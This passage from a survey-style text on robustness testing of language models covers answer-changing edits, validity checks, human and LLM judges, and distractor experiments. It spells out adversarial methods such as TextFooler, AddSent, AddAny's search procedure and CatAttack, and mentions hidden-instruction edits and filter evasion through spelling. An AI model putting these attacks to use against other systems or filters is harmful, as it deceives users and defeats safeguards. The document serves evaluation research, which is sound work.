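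| Judging whether a film review is positive | 0.0 | 16.7 | 3.6 |
| Detecting a contradiction in a dialogue | 1.0 | 25.0 | 8.4 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 7.1 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Finding and classifying names | 7.3 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| School mathematics | 1.0 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Following instructions | 6.2 | 23.0 | 8.8 |

Negation caused more flips than spelling on every task. Each figure is based on about 100 pairs, so the exact values are uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for negation in mathematics is 3.4 to 13.7. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute the mathematics failures to models relying on memorisation and overlooking the changed premise. This is plausible, but *U* alone can't show it because it doesn't record which wrong answer a model gave.

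A high *U* doesn't always mean that an edit did harm, since *U* also counts pairs in which the model gets only the altered version right. Replacing names with ones from other regions caused the most flips in the name-finding task, with an average *U* of 25.8 across the eight models. In most of those cases, the new names were easier for the models to find.

Reasoning models were not consistently steadier than the others. GPT-5 was steadier in mathematics, averaging 1.6 against 5.5 for Llama 3.1, but Llama 3.1 was steadier in finding names, with 6.4 against 9.3 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for DeepSeek R1. Some of the reasoning models' flips may be due to chance, because these models ran at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, while the other large models ran at one that suppresses most of this variation.

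Larger models did better mainly on superficial edits. In mathematics, the flip rate for spelling edits fell from 10% with the smallest version of Llama 3.1 to 2% with the largest, but the rate for negation fell only from 22% to 18%. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit the text contained made no consistent difference.

GPT-4o both wrote the edits and was tested on them, which might have given it an advantage. Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear link between how well it produced a kind of edit and how well it performed on text edited that way.

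### Why answer-preserving edits are not enough

Suppose a program answers every question with the first number in the passage. It gets the original clinic item right. The next table shows its answers after eight edits to the passage, four of which preserve the gold answer.

| Edited passage | Gold answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The new clinic opens at 9 on weekdays. | 9 | 9 |
| The clinnic opens at 9 on weekdays. | 9 | 9 |
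| The clinic opens at 9 from Monday to Friday. | 9 | 9 |
| The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays. The pharmacy opens at 8 on Tuesdays. | 9 | 9 |
| The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays except Tuesday, when it opens at 11. | 11 | 9 |
| The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays and an hour later on Tuesdays. | 10 | 9 |
| The clinic opens at 9 on some weekdays. | Not stated | 9 |
| The clinic opens at 9 on weekends. | Not stated | 9 |

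The program never reads the question. It scores 100% on the answer-preserving edits and 0% on the answer-changing ones, so a test with only answer-preserving edits would make it look perfectly robust.

Pooling the two groups gives an accuracy of 50% and a *U* of 50. If 90% of the edits preserved the answer, the same program would have an accuracy of 90% and a *U* of 10. A pooled score therefore depends heavily on the proportion of edits that preserve the answer.

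The choice of answer-changing edits matters too. The program would pass if the tester changed "9" to "10", because the new number is still the first one in the passage. Similarly, CheckList's airline test requires only that the score not rise after an insult, so a model that gives every tweet the same score passes.

*U* doesn't show which group the flips come from, so some testers report the two groups separately. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that rate how well a caption fits a picture. It reports how much the rating changes after a paraphrase, and how often the model rates the true caption above one with a wrong object, colour or number. A model that rates all captions equally would do perfectly on the paraphrases and get none of the comparisons right.

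Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories and measured how similar the new lists were to the old ones. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means the same content. They acknowledge that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

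As a partial safeguard, they measured how similar each model's lists were for unrelated cases. These baselines ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. A model that gave the same generic list for every case would have a baseline of 1, which its stability score couldn't exceed. But a model that responded only to the general topic of each case could still do well, because the comparison doesn't include small edits that change what matters morally.

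Training on answer-preserving edits alone can make overstability worse. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and randomly replaced words with synonyms during training. Attacks that searched for synonym swaps that would wrongly change the model's answer succeeded 31% of the time after ordinary training and 10% after the synonym training. But attacks that swapped in a word of opposite meaning, to see whether the model would wrongly keep its answer, succeeded 56% of the time after ordinary training and 67% after the synonym training.

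When Chen and colleagues also trained the model to treat opposites as different, the second rate fell to 33%. Synonym swaps then succeeded 28% of the time, only slightly less often than after ordinary training.

### Questions that change while the answer does not

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) looked directly for overstability, which they call "undersensitivity". They tested BERT on SQuAD 2.0, a version of the Wikipedia question set that includes questions the paragraph doesn't answer. The model had learned from such questions to reply that there is no answer.

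One paragraph describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. Welbl and colleagues then replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer". The question no longer had an answer, but BERT still gave "San Mateo", now with 99% probability.

A program found such cases by replacing names in the question with others of the same type, such as one place for another. A replacement counted as a success only if the model kept its answer and became more confident in it. The program succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had originally tried to answer. In a sample of 100 successes, 84 of the new questions were valid. RoBERTa was fooled less often, with a rate of 34.5%.

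These are worst-case rates, since the program could try up to 7,680 altered versions of each question.

Welbl and colleagues then trained BERT on additional questions with randomly replaced names, using "no answer" as the gold answer. The attack's success rate fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, while the overall F1 score stayed at 76.5. But F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones, so the model probably abstained more often after this training.

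That can't be the whole explanation, because the training also raised the F1 score from 66.0 to 70.3 on Jia and Liang's questions with an added misleading sentence, all of which have answers.

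## Checking that an altered item is fair

An edited text may not support the answer the tester has chosen for it. A program that swaps in synonyms may choose a word that means something else, and the tester then marks the model wrong for reading the new word correctly. If 100 of the 1,000 items in a suite have a wrong gold answer, a model that understands every item scores only 90%. Testers therefore try to confirm that each altered item is valid, meaning that competent readers would accept its gold answer. They often put further limits on the edits.

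### Four kinds of constraint

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues count an edit as a success only if it makes the model fail and meets every constraint the tester set. They sort the constraints that researchers had used by 2020 into four kinds. For each kind, the table shows an edit to "The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays" that breaks it.

| Constraint | Edit that breaks it | Common measure |
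|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The clinic opens at 9 on weekends. | Embedding similarity, human ratings |
| Correct grammar | The clinic open at 9 on weekdays. | Grammar checker |
| Closeness to the original | Patients can come in from nine o'clock, Monday to Friday. | Edit distance |
| Not suspicious to a reader | The clinic unfastens at 9 on weekdays. | People guess whether a program altered the text |

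Few tests need all four. A test of typos has to allow misspellings, and a test of paraphrase has to allow a large edit distance. Whether a sentence looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since one that seems normal in a child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

Preserving an item's meaning does not guarantee that the altered item is valid. Morris and colleagues give the example of a task in which the model classifies a passage as modern or early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct answer.

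**Meaning.** Software usually compares meanings through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to words or sentences so that similar texts get similar lists. Treating two such lists as vectors *u* and *v*, the tester computes their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some researchers set a maximum distance between the vectors instead of a minimum similarity. For vectors of length 1, the two tests are equivalent because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*). A minimum similarity of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a maximum distance of about 0.45.

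Embeddings can make words with opposite meanings look similar, because such words often appear in similar sentences. Some word embeddings correct for this, imperfectly, by pushing opposites apart. TextFooler, a program that replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes, used such embeddings and also compared whole sentences. It still changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a review. The classifier then classified the review as positive, which is arguably correct for the altered text.

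Human ratings can also be wrong, because people asked how similar two sentences are tend to give a high rating if the sentences share most of their words, even if they mean different things. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark.

**Grammar.** LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, applies thousands of hand-written rules, but it can't detect when a grammatical sentence makes no sense. For example, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is grammatical. Rule-based checkers also have trouble with unusual formatting, such as film reviews stored in lower case.

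**Closeness.** Edit distance is exact, but it ignores meaning, as the clinic passage with an added "never" showed.

The usual way to check whether altered texts look suspicious is to mix them with originals and have people guess which are which. If they can't tell, they will be right about half the time. The originals are needed because real writing can also look odd. Five of ten judges thought a program had altered one genuine review that described "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue".

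### What the checks found between 2020 and 2023

Morris and colleagues applied these checks to TextFooler and to GeneticAttack, another program that substitutes synonyms. LanguageTool found 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals, including kinds that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, the number of times "a" came before a plural noun rose from 20 to 294. The average score for preserving meaning was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the pass mark.

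They then made TextFooler stricter by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and rejecting any edit that introduced a grammar error. They set the two similarity thresholds by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT with film-review sentences.

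| | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, out of 5 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Edits that introduced grammar errors | 28.3% | 0% |
| People's accuracy at spotting altered texts | 69.2% | 58.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On all five datasets tested, the attack success rate fell from at least 85% to below 15%. The word threshold mattered most. On business reviews, 5.3% of attacks succeeded with all the constraints in place. Removing the grammar check raised this to 5.8%, while removing the word threshold raised it to 74.6%. Much of BERT's apparent fragility therefore came from replacements that were not really synonyms.

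Some of BERT's weakness was real. It correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films". The strict thresholds probably also rejected some fair edits that would have fooled BERT, so 10.6% is not an upper limit on its weakness.

Looser constraints can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, GeneticAttack's search method did slightly better.

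*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) collected 1.5 million edits, made by twelve methods, that had each caused a classifier to change its answer. For 5,581 of the edited texts, five people rated how positive or abusive the text was. Their ratings matched the original label for 51% of the sentiment texts and 81% of the abuse-detection texts. In one failure, a method changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic" and counted the classifier's new answer, positive, as an error.

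The way these texts were chosen probably lowers both percentages. A program that keeps trying replacements until the classifier changes its answer will often stop at one that actually changes the sentiment. The percentages might be higher for a sample that also included edits that left the classifier's answer unchanged. Originally positive or negative texts also counted as having lost their label if their median rating was neutral, so some had become unclear without being reversed.

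People also disagree with the gold answers of unedited texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people a mixture of original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-level methods. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews. The edits therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the altered reviews.

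Participants gave the expected label to 87.5% of the reviews altered by the best method, close to the rate for the original reviews. For BAE and CLARE, the rate was 55.4%, little better than chance. Both use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, and a word that fits can easily have the opposite meaning.

TextFooler scored 85.9%, even though its edits had failed the earlier test of meaning. A clumsy replacement can make a review's meaning less clear while leaving it recognisably negative. Whether such an item is fair depends on the task the tester gives the model.

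### Filtering by people

When software produces so many bad items, a tester can keep only those that people approve. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a test suite in this way, starting from five established language tasks:

1. They ran automatic attacks on three models and kept the items that fooled all three.
2. They discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level edits, they kept those whose embeddings were closest to the original.
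3. Five people labelled each remaining item. All of them had passed a practice round with at least 85% correct.
4. They kept an item only if at least four of the five agreed and the majority label matched the original one.

The filter kept typos that did not confuse readers. Wang and colleagues did not apply it to added distractors, such as random web links, because they regarded these as valid by definition.

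Wang and colleagues report that about 90% of the automatic items were invalid or ambiguous, but that figure is the share rejected for any reason, and their breakdown gives a lower one. Between 60% and 80% of the items failed the automatic steps because they did not fool all three models or changed too many words. An item that fools only one model may still be fair. Of the items that people read, roughly half or more failed, most often because the annotators disagreed.

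The human check improved the labels. On the film-review task, agreement between annotators rose from 0.26 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models still did badly on the remaining items. DeBERTa, one of the strongest models tested, averaged 92.7 on the original tasks and 60.9 on the filtered suite. Most of the suite's items had already fooled three similar models, so the low score shows that fair items can cause failures but does not measure how common such items are.

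All these figures describe the editing programs and classifiers of roughly 2018 to 2021. Current language models write much more fluent edits, but they still produce bad items, as GPT-4o did when it put "sprat birds" into a mathematics problem.

### How suspicious edited text looks

An altered text can be valid without looking natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an attack on a system with human readers needs to be both. For example, a phishing email that gets past a spam filter is useless if its strange vocabulary alerts the recipient. Participants in their study thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited reviews and 21.4% of the originals.

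A yes-or-no question doesn't show how sure people are. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, therefore asked people to rate texts from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Original film reviews averaged 2.05 and edited ones 2.42. The averages for the four editing methods ranged from 2.23 to 2.68, all on the human side of the midpoint, 3.

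Three annotators rated each of 315 sentences and were unanimous on only 43. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the texts were altered, the average rating for all texts rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the methods ranked in the same order.

The share of texts counted as suspicious depends heavily on the cut-off used to turn the ratings back into yes-or-no answers. If only 4 and 5 count as suspicious, people suspected 27% of the edited texts and 17% of the originals. If everything above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues note that the second cut-off brings the result for edited texts closer to Dyrmishi's 60.3%, but it also counts most genuine reviews as suspicious, which Dyrmishi's participants did not do.

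Suspicion had almost no correlation with standard measures of how similar an edited text is to its original (−0.14 to 0.02). Tonni and colleagues conclude that suspicion is a separate dimension of quality. This is plausible, but nearly all their edited texts were very close to the originals, and a correlation is hard to detect when one measure barely varies.

They also trained a program to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated only moderately with people's judgements (0.515), but were still useful as an extra constraint on TextFooler. In 18 of 23 pairs, most people thought the constrained version looked more human than the ordinary one. TextFooler's first attempts at these 23 texts had looked especially bad, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

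Other researchers reject the requirement that readers not notice the change. Someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter needs readers to understand it, but doesn't care whether they notice the odd spelling. A tester checking whether a model can handle typos also has no reason to hide them.

### Language models as judges

Checking thousands of items by hand is expensive, so some testers now ask a language model whether an edit is fair. Khoi-Nguyen Tran of IBM did this in 2026 for *perturber*, the library of small edits. He gave 313 pairs of original and altered texts to Llama-3.3-70B and asked whether the two texts in each pair meant the same thing.

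Edits count as in scope in *perturber* if they are natural, preserve the meaning and could come from a real user. On average, the judge found the meaning unchanged in 67% of these edits. As a control, Tran included edits that deliberately change the content, such as adding hidden instructions. The judge found the meaning unchanged in 15% of those, so it was not simply approving everything.

The rate was 1.00 for changes to layout, for equivalent forms such as straight and curly quotation marks, and for extra characters at the ends of the text. It was 0.74 for word-level edits and lower still for edits that disguise characters or put an emotional phrase in front of the question. Tran considers those low scores unsurprising, because a person can still recover the disguised words and an added phrase does change the message. He may be right, but an edit that had broken the text would also get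 a low score, and he had no human ratings to separate the two cases.

The judge would give a high score even if a bug had left the text unchanged, because the meaning would be the same. Tran therefore also measured edit distance to confirm that the text had changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance was 0.13 for character edits and reached 0.52 for rewrites by a language model.

Tran decided against embedding similarity for this purpose because it tended to rise and fall with the judge's verdicts (rank correlation 0.57) and so would add little. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.37 with the verdicts. Tran calls this nearly independent, which overstates it, but edit distance at least measures something different from meaning.

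The check used only six source texts, so the rates for particular edits are rough. At least one verdict looks doubtful, because the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

*Brittlebench* uses a looser test. Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if the gold answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. This test allows an emotional opening phrase, even if it changes the message.

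GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered by the four kinds of edit most likely to cause trouble: typos, deleting common words, merging words and splitting words. It rejected five, a pass rate of 99.8%. The failures involved small but essential words. For instance, splitting "greater than" can damage a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities unclear.

Three experts also labelled 35 items for each combination of benchmark and edit, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. If GPT-5 passed nearly everything in this smaller sample too, most of the disagreements must be items that GPT-5 passed and the experts rejected. The true pass rate may therefore be closer to 94% than to 99.8%.

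Much of the gap between *perturber*'s 0.74 for word-level edits and *Brittlebench*'s 99.8% probably reflects the different questions, though the texts and judges also differ. The looser test is enough when the tester only counts correct answers. A tester who compares free-form replies to two versions of a prompt needs the stricter test because there is no gold answer to rely on.

Romanou and colleagues asked three people to rate the quality of paraphrases from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which could mean that the paraphrases were good or that the raters were not paying attention. To tell which, the researchers had mixed in deliberately bad paraphrases, which made up about 5% of the sample.

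### Natural and deliberate edits

An edit can pass every check on meaning and still be one that no user would make. By default, *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more typos than most people make. *perturber* requires that a real user "could" produce each edit, a rule broad enough to allow Cyrillic lookalike letters and invisible marks that reverse the displayed text.

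Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, argue for testing models with changes that people have really made. They point out that artificial edits may never occur in practice, and that testers who rely on them may miss the problems that do. They took reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, replaced each passage with a later revision from Wikipedia's history, and kept a question only if its gold answers still appeared in the new text.

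Ordinary revisions lowered the F1 scores of older models such as BERT by about 3% at most on the two versions of SQuAD. Wu and colleagues then gave newer models two sets of questions that the older models had failed after a revision. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other. These drops show that newer models share some of the older models' weaknesses, but not how often a typical revision causes an error, because the questions were chosen from known failures.

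One reason to test deliberate edits is that some users make them. Asthana and colleagues note that spammers had been altering text to evade filters for nearly twenty years. Testing only accidental errors would not show how a filter handles deliberate evasion.

Deliberate edits are also easier to learn from, because the tester can change one thing at a time. A Wikipedia revision may correct the grammar, add a fact and reorder a sentence at once. When Wu and colleagues classified revisions by purpose, they found roughly the same mix of purposes whether or not the revisions caused errors. Well-meant copy-editing often caused failures, while vandalism sometimes helped a model find the answer. The location of the change seemed to matter, since the sentence containing the answer was untouched in 71.5% of the harmless cases but only 34.5% of the harmful ones.

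The training experiments also weaken the case for using only natural edits. Training the older models on artificial edits made them better at handling natural ones, and sometimes helped more than training on natural edits did. The two kinds of edit therefore seem to expose some of the same weaknesses.

Estimating how often users will run into errors requires natural edits, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Deliberate edits work better for testing whether a model ignores negation or can resist an attacker.

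Natural edits need checking too. Two people, with a third to settle disagreements, examined 210 cases in which a revision of a SQuAD 2.0 passage had caused an error, and found 86% valid. In the rest, the revised passage no longer clearly supported the gold answer, even though the answer's words still appeared in it. Wu and colleagues report a much larger average drop, 22%, on DROP's counting and arithmetic questions, but they did not check those items by hand. A revision that corrects a date or a score could easily change the result of a calculation.

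## Adding text

A tester can add anything from a single character to a whole conversation. The table lists common kinds of addition, using the question "When does the clinic open on Tuesday?" and the original passage "The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays."

| What the tester adds | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Characters or spaces | The cli nic opens at 9 on weekdays. | Readers can no longer make out the word |
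| A modifier inside a sentence | The clinic by the station opens at 9 on weekdays. | The modifier changes the claim, as "usually" would |
| A lookalike fact | The pharmacy opens at 8 on Tuesdays. | The fact answers the question under another name |
| An unrelated document | An encyclopedia article about tea | The article happens to contain the answer |
| Earlier conversation | Ten messages about a train journey | An earlier instruction still applies |

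The gold answer should stay 9 in all five examples. Extra characters and spaces, which *Brittlebench* also uses, test for oversensitivity, while a lookalike fact tests for overstability. Testers also add false premises to questions, in which case the model should usually object or abstain.

### Keeping the answer intact

The added text must not contradict or supply the gold answer. If it supplies the answer, a model can succeed without finding the original evidence.

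*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) shows that distractors can reduce accuracy when they contradict the evidence. A model had to find a numeric code in a text that also contained up to 100 distractors. Distractors that gave a different kind of code, such as a "backup code", did not reduce accuracy. Other distractors were decoys that repeated the evidence sentence with a different number. One decoy among fifty distractors cut accuracy from 100% to 67%, and two cut it to 33%.

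The paper treats this as interference with retrieval. But a decoy sentence that matches the evidence except for its number contradicts the evidence, and the text gives no way to tell which number is right. Random guessing would score 50% with one decoy and 33% with two. With about 15 trials per setting, the results are hard to tell apart from guessing.

Other additions hint at a wrong answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CatAttack, a method that appends irrelevant text to mathematics problems. One addition is a fact about how much cats sleep, and another is a question about whether the answer could be around 175. A model misled by the second may be deferring to what looks like the user's opinion, which is a different fault from being distracted.

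A tester can separate the effect of the added words from the effect of the extra length by comparing the item with another of the same length, or by keeping the length fixed and changing only the kind of text added.

### A misleading sentence, step by step

Jia and Liang's main adversary, AddSent, builds a sentence from a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

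1. The program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that have similar embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang had written one fake answer for each of 26 types, and the one for this type is "Central Park".
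3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five paid workers each correct the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the gold answer.

AddSent keeps the approved version that hurts the model's performance most. When Jia and Liang checked 100 failures by hand, they found one added sentence that contradicted the gold answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

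The ten-word strings mentioned earlier come from a second adversary, AddAny, which ignores grammar. It starts with random common words and improves them one position at a time. For each position it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question. It keeps the word *x* that gives the lowest expected F1 score:

$$\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid p+s_x,\,q)\;\mathrm{F1}(\hat a, a)$$

Here *s*ₓ is the ten-word string with *x* in the position under test, *p* is the paragraph, *q* is the question, *a* is the gold answer, and *P* is the probability the model gives to each possible answer *â*. The search uses probabilities because changing one word often leaves the model's top answer the same, even when the change is progress.

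For a ten-word question, one pass over the string takes up to 300 tries. The program stops once the model's answer shares no words with the gold answer. If three passes fail, it starts four more random strings and works on all five for up to three more passes. The resulting text doesn't contradict anything because it is gibberish.

The table gives average F1 scores for the reading systems of the time.

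| Added text | Systems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 16 | 75.4 | 36.4 |
| An approved sentence chosen at random | 16 | 75.4 | 46.6 |
| AddSent | 4 | 75.7 | 31.3 |
| AddAny | 4 | 75.7 | 6.7 |
| AddAny without the question's words | 4 | 75.7 | 46.1 |

These figures are dated, but the comparisons are still useful. A random approved sentence caused most of the drop in scores that AddSent did, so the weakness didn't depend on tuning the sentence to each system. AddAny lowered scores far more when it could use words from the question.

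People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5 with AddSent. Much of that drop is an artefact of the scoring. AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions of each question, and at least one group of readers may well slip up. With a randomly chosen approved sentence, people scored 89.2. When people answered wrongly under AddSent, 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four systems.

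Jia and Liang also retrained one system on items with added sentences, which raised its score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph, the retrained system scored 39.2 and the original 34.3. The retrained system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid answering with names such as Jeff Dean. A suite that always puts the same kind of text in the same place can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

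### Modifiers inside a sentence

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds text inside existing sentences. It uses grammar rules to find phrases that can take a modifier, such as a relative clause or a prepositional phrase. It then generates modifiers with a text generator and keeps those that most reduce the tested model's confidence in the correct label.

Adding a modifier can easily change how two texts relate, so the program needs a special rule for pairs that mean the same thing. It may expand only a phrase that both texts share, and must add the same words to both. In one pair of questions about vehicle accessories "that most people don't know about", it added "whom I interviewed" after "most people" in each. The questions still meant the same thing, but BERT now labelled them as different.

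BERT's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 44.2% on such question pairs, and from 92.0% to 16.4% on film reviews. BERT scored 96.4% and 87.9% on unaltered items longer than the average successful attack, so length did not cause the drop. People gave the expected label to 80.0% of the altered question pairs and 85.0% of the originals.

Robustness to word substitution did not carry over to added modifiers. Shao and colleagues tested a film-review classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand synonym swaps, with a mathematical guarantee. TextFooler, the synonym program described earlier, reduced its accuracy to 10.0% and an ordinary classifier's to 0.4%. When AdvExpander added modifiers, the classifier trained to withstand swaps scored 6.6%, below the ordinary one's 10.9%. Training another model on TextFooler's edits raised its accuracy under AdvExpander only from 23.8% to 24.1%.

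### Documents and chats

Language models now often work with search results, tool outputs and long conversations, much of which may be irrelevant. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench to test how well models handle irrelevant text. Its 11 datasets cover questions about retrieved documents, reasoning, tool use and "alignment", which here means tests for social bias and for signs of self-awareness or a survival instinct.

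Each model sees 2,766 items in each of four settings: unaltered, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with lookalike text that seems relevant but doesn't help. For the document questions, the lookalikes came from the original datasets. For other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models tested, wrote them and then checked that each one left the question's meaning intact and did not contain or imply the gold answer. The checks removed 2.7% of the items.

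The table gives the published averages for four of them.

| Model | Unaltered | Random documents | Random chats | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The losses varied by task. With lookalikes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of document questions, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On most tasks, an item counts as correct if any of several attempts succeeds, so the scores are not comparable with ordinary accuracy.

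Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80%, a figure that comes from the last row, where 32.4 falls to 6.3. The averages are harmonic means:

$$H=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

With this formula, a single score near zero can greatly lower the average. The small DeepSeek model scored 0.8 on a retail customer service task, which adds 1.25 to the sum in the denominator, while the other ten tasks together add 0.49. The model's ordinary average falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of about 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average falls from 80.2 to 57.0, a loss of 29% instead of the published 38%.

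The claim by Lee and colleagues that random text alone can undermine a model's alignment also needs correcting. They cite falls on BBQ, the test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. Their results table lists both low scores under lookalikes. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. The claim fits some smaller models better. For example, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fell from 82.0 to 54.0 with random documents.

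*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new model, reports that irrelevant documents cut the model's factual scores by 30–40%. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%. The prompt began with four worked examples whose documents supported the answers, unlike the documents for the test question, so the model may have been following the pattern of the examples as well as being distracted.

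Earlier conversation is harder to study because some of it may be relevant. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns of a dialogue to about 10% after the twentieth. Replacing the dialogue with a verified summary raised accuracy over 100 turns by 55 percentage points for Llama-3 70B and 59 for Gemma 3 12B. But the summary probably also helps by giving the model the current state of the task, so the gain is not a pure measure of the harm from irrelevant text.

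### Number and placement of distractors

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the length of the input fixed, at up to about 128,000 tokens, and changed only what filled it. One passage contained the answer. A share *p* of the others were hard distractors, Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that did not contain the answer. The rest were random passages or filler such as "The grass is green." They measured how much of the damage came from the first tenth:

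$$\text{drop ratio}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(0\%)-\mathrm{Acc}(10\%)}{\mathrm{Acc}(0\%)-\mathrm{Acc}(100\%)}$$

If every hard distractor did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, it was 0.58. Most other combinations of model, dataset and length also gave ratios well above 0.1, although in a few the first tenth did no harm.

Gao, Chen and Huang explain the pattern by attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when a model produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so passages compete for them. The weight on the passage with the answer is approximately

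$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c}$$

Here *a* is the total pull that weak distractors would have if they filled all the distractor space, *b* is the same quantity for hard distractors, and *c* is the pull of the remaining text. All three are relative to the pull of the passage with the answer. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, a hard token had on average about 340 times the pull of a filler token, so *b* is about 340*a*.

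If the distractors' pull is large enough that we can ignore the 1 and *c*, raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 increases the denominator from *a* to 0.9*a* + 34*a* = 34.9*a*. The weight on the right passage falls to about 3% of its original value. Replacing all the remaining filler with hard distractors lowers it to 0.3%, so nearly all the loss comes from replacing the first tenth of the filler. Accuracy falls much less than attention, so the formula explains the shape of the curve better than the size of the drop.

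Removing some of the hard distractors should therefore help little, and experiments support this. Gao, Chen and Huang cut inputs from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 by removing either hard or random passages. Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both cases, which suggests that the shorter input was responsible. Removing hard passages was clearly better than removing random ones only at 27,000 tokens, when hard passages made up 3% of the distractors.

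Adding many distractors can also do almost no harm. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to four-step deduction problems. Mistral Small 3.2 and the largest Gemma 3 model solved every problem with 128 irrelevant rules, while Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy had dropped to 90% with only 32.

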